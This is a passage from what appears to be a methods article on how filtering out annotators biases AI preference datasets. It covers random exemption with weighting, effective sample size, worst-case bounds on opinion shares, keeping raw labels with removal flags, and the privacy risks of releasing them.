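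A developer can fix this in advance by exempting some people from the minimum at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people meet the minimum, and the developer also admits a random 10% of the other 800. Those 80 people each get a weight of 10, and their chance of being kept is known exactly because the developer chose it. The unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The usual formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. Here it gives 1,000² / (200 × 1² + 80 × 10²), or about 122, although 280 people took part. An unbiased estimate with this lower precision is often more useful than a precise estimate that represents only the people who met the minimum.

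### Bounds for unknown opinions

A developer that knows only how many people it removed can still calculate the lowest and highest possible results for the full population. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of people, and 70% of those kept prefer A. Those supporters make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the population. Total support for A is therefore between 42%, if none of the removed people prefer A, and 82%, if all of them do.

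The distance between the bounds equals the share of people removed. If 5% were removed and 60% of the rest prefer A, A's support among all the original participants is between 57% and 62%, so A must have a majority. If 40% were removed, the range is 36% to 76%, and either response could be more popular.

Often, a more informative question is how different the people removed would have to be to overturn the result. In the first example, A loses its majority only if fewer than 20% of the people removed prefer it, compared with 70% of those kept. Readers can judge whether a gap that large is plausible. If they think the two groups differ by at most 20 points, the range for A's overall support narrows to between 62% and 78%.

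A small follow-up survey narrows the range of possible support much further. If the developer asks a random 100 of the people removed and 50 prefer A, estimated support in the population is 42% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. The follow-up adds a margin of error of only about 4 points, because its result applies to only 40% of the population. This assumes nearly everyone sampled answers.

The calculation should leave out participants who aren't in the target population. If a quarter of the removed participants were bots, the range for real people would be 47% to 80%.

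Bounds are of little use for personalization gains. Accuracy can in principle rise or fall by up to 100 points, so if the 20% of people with long histories gain 6 points, the average change across all users could be anywhere from −78.8 to 81.2 points. To give a useful estimate of that average, a developer needs at least some results for light users.

### Keeping the raw labels

Most of these methods require answers that researchers often throw away. When Fleisig and colleagues asked for the unfiltered versions of published datasets, they found that spam annotators' answers had often been lost, and some datasets that once included them were no longer available. Ramírez and colleagues found that only 9% of papers provided the data their experiments produced.

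A better practice is to keep every judgment and mark the ones the developer would exclude. Each row needs the item, the answer, a random code for the annotator, their scores on any checks and every removal rule they failed. If only the first failed rule is recorded, other researchers can't undo one filter at a time. With all of them recorded, a researcher who thinks an agreement test removed minority annotators can readmit the people who failed only that test, while still excluding those who failed attention checks.

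Researchers can also report how much their own filter changes their results. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team handled quality control and could exclude annotators only for reasons unrelated to the metrics under comparison. The team removed one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. When a filter removes more people, a developer could report the main result at several cutoffs, including no removals and the 5% limit that Fleisig and colleagues suggest.

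Releasing everything can lower the quality of training data, because someone may train on the whole file without noticing the flags. The developer can make the filtered version the default download and put the excluded judgments in a separate file. It should also keep some check questions private, since future spam annotators could learn to recognize published ones.

Privacy is the harder problem. Weighting works better with detailed information about each person, but in a dataset of 1,500 people, country, age, religion and occupation together can identify someone. A removal flag adds to the harm because it could label a worker who had a bad day as a spammer. If anyone has withdrawn consent, the developer should delete their answers and keep only the number of people who withdrew. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive details when these are unnecessary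 or unsafe.

Reporting only broad age bands and regions reduces the risk of identifying participants, as does limiting access to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. A company that can't release individual answers could still let outsiders propose alternative filters, then run those filters itself and publish the results. Outsiders would have to trust the company's calculations, but they would learn more than they can from a dataset that contains only the people who passed the original filter.
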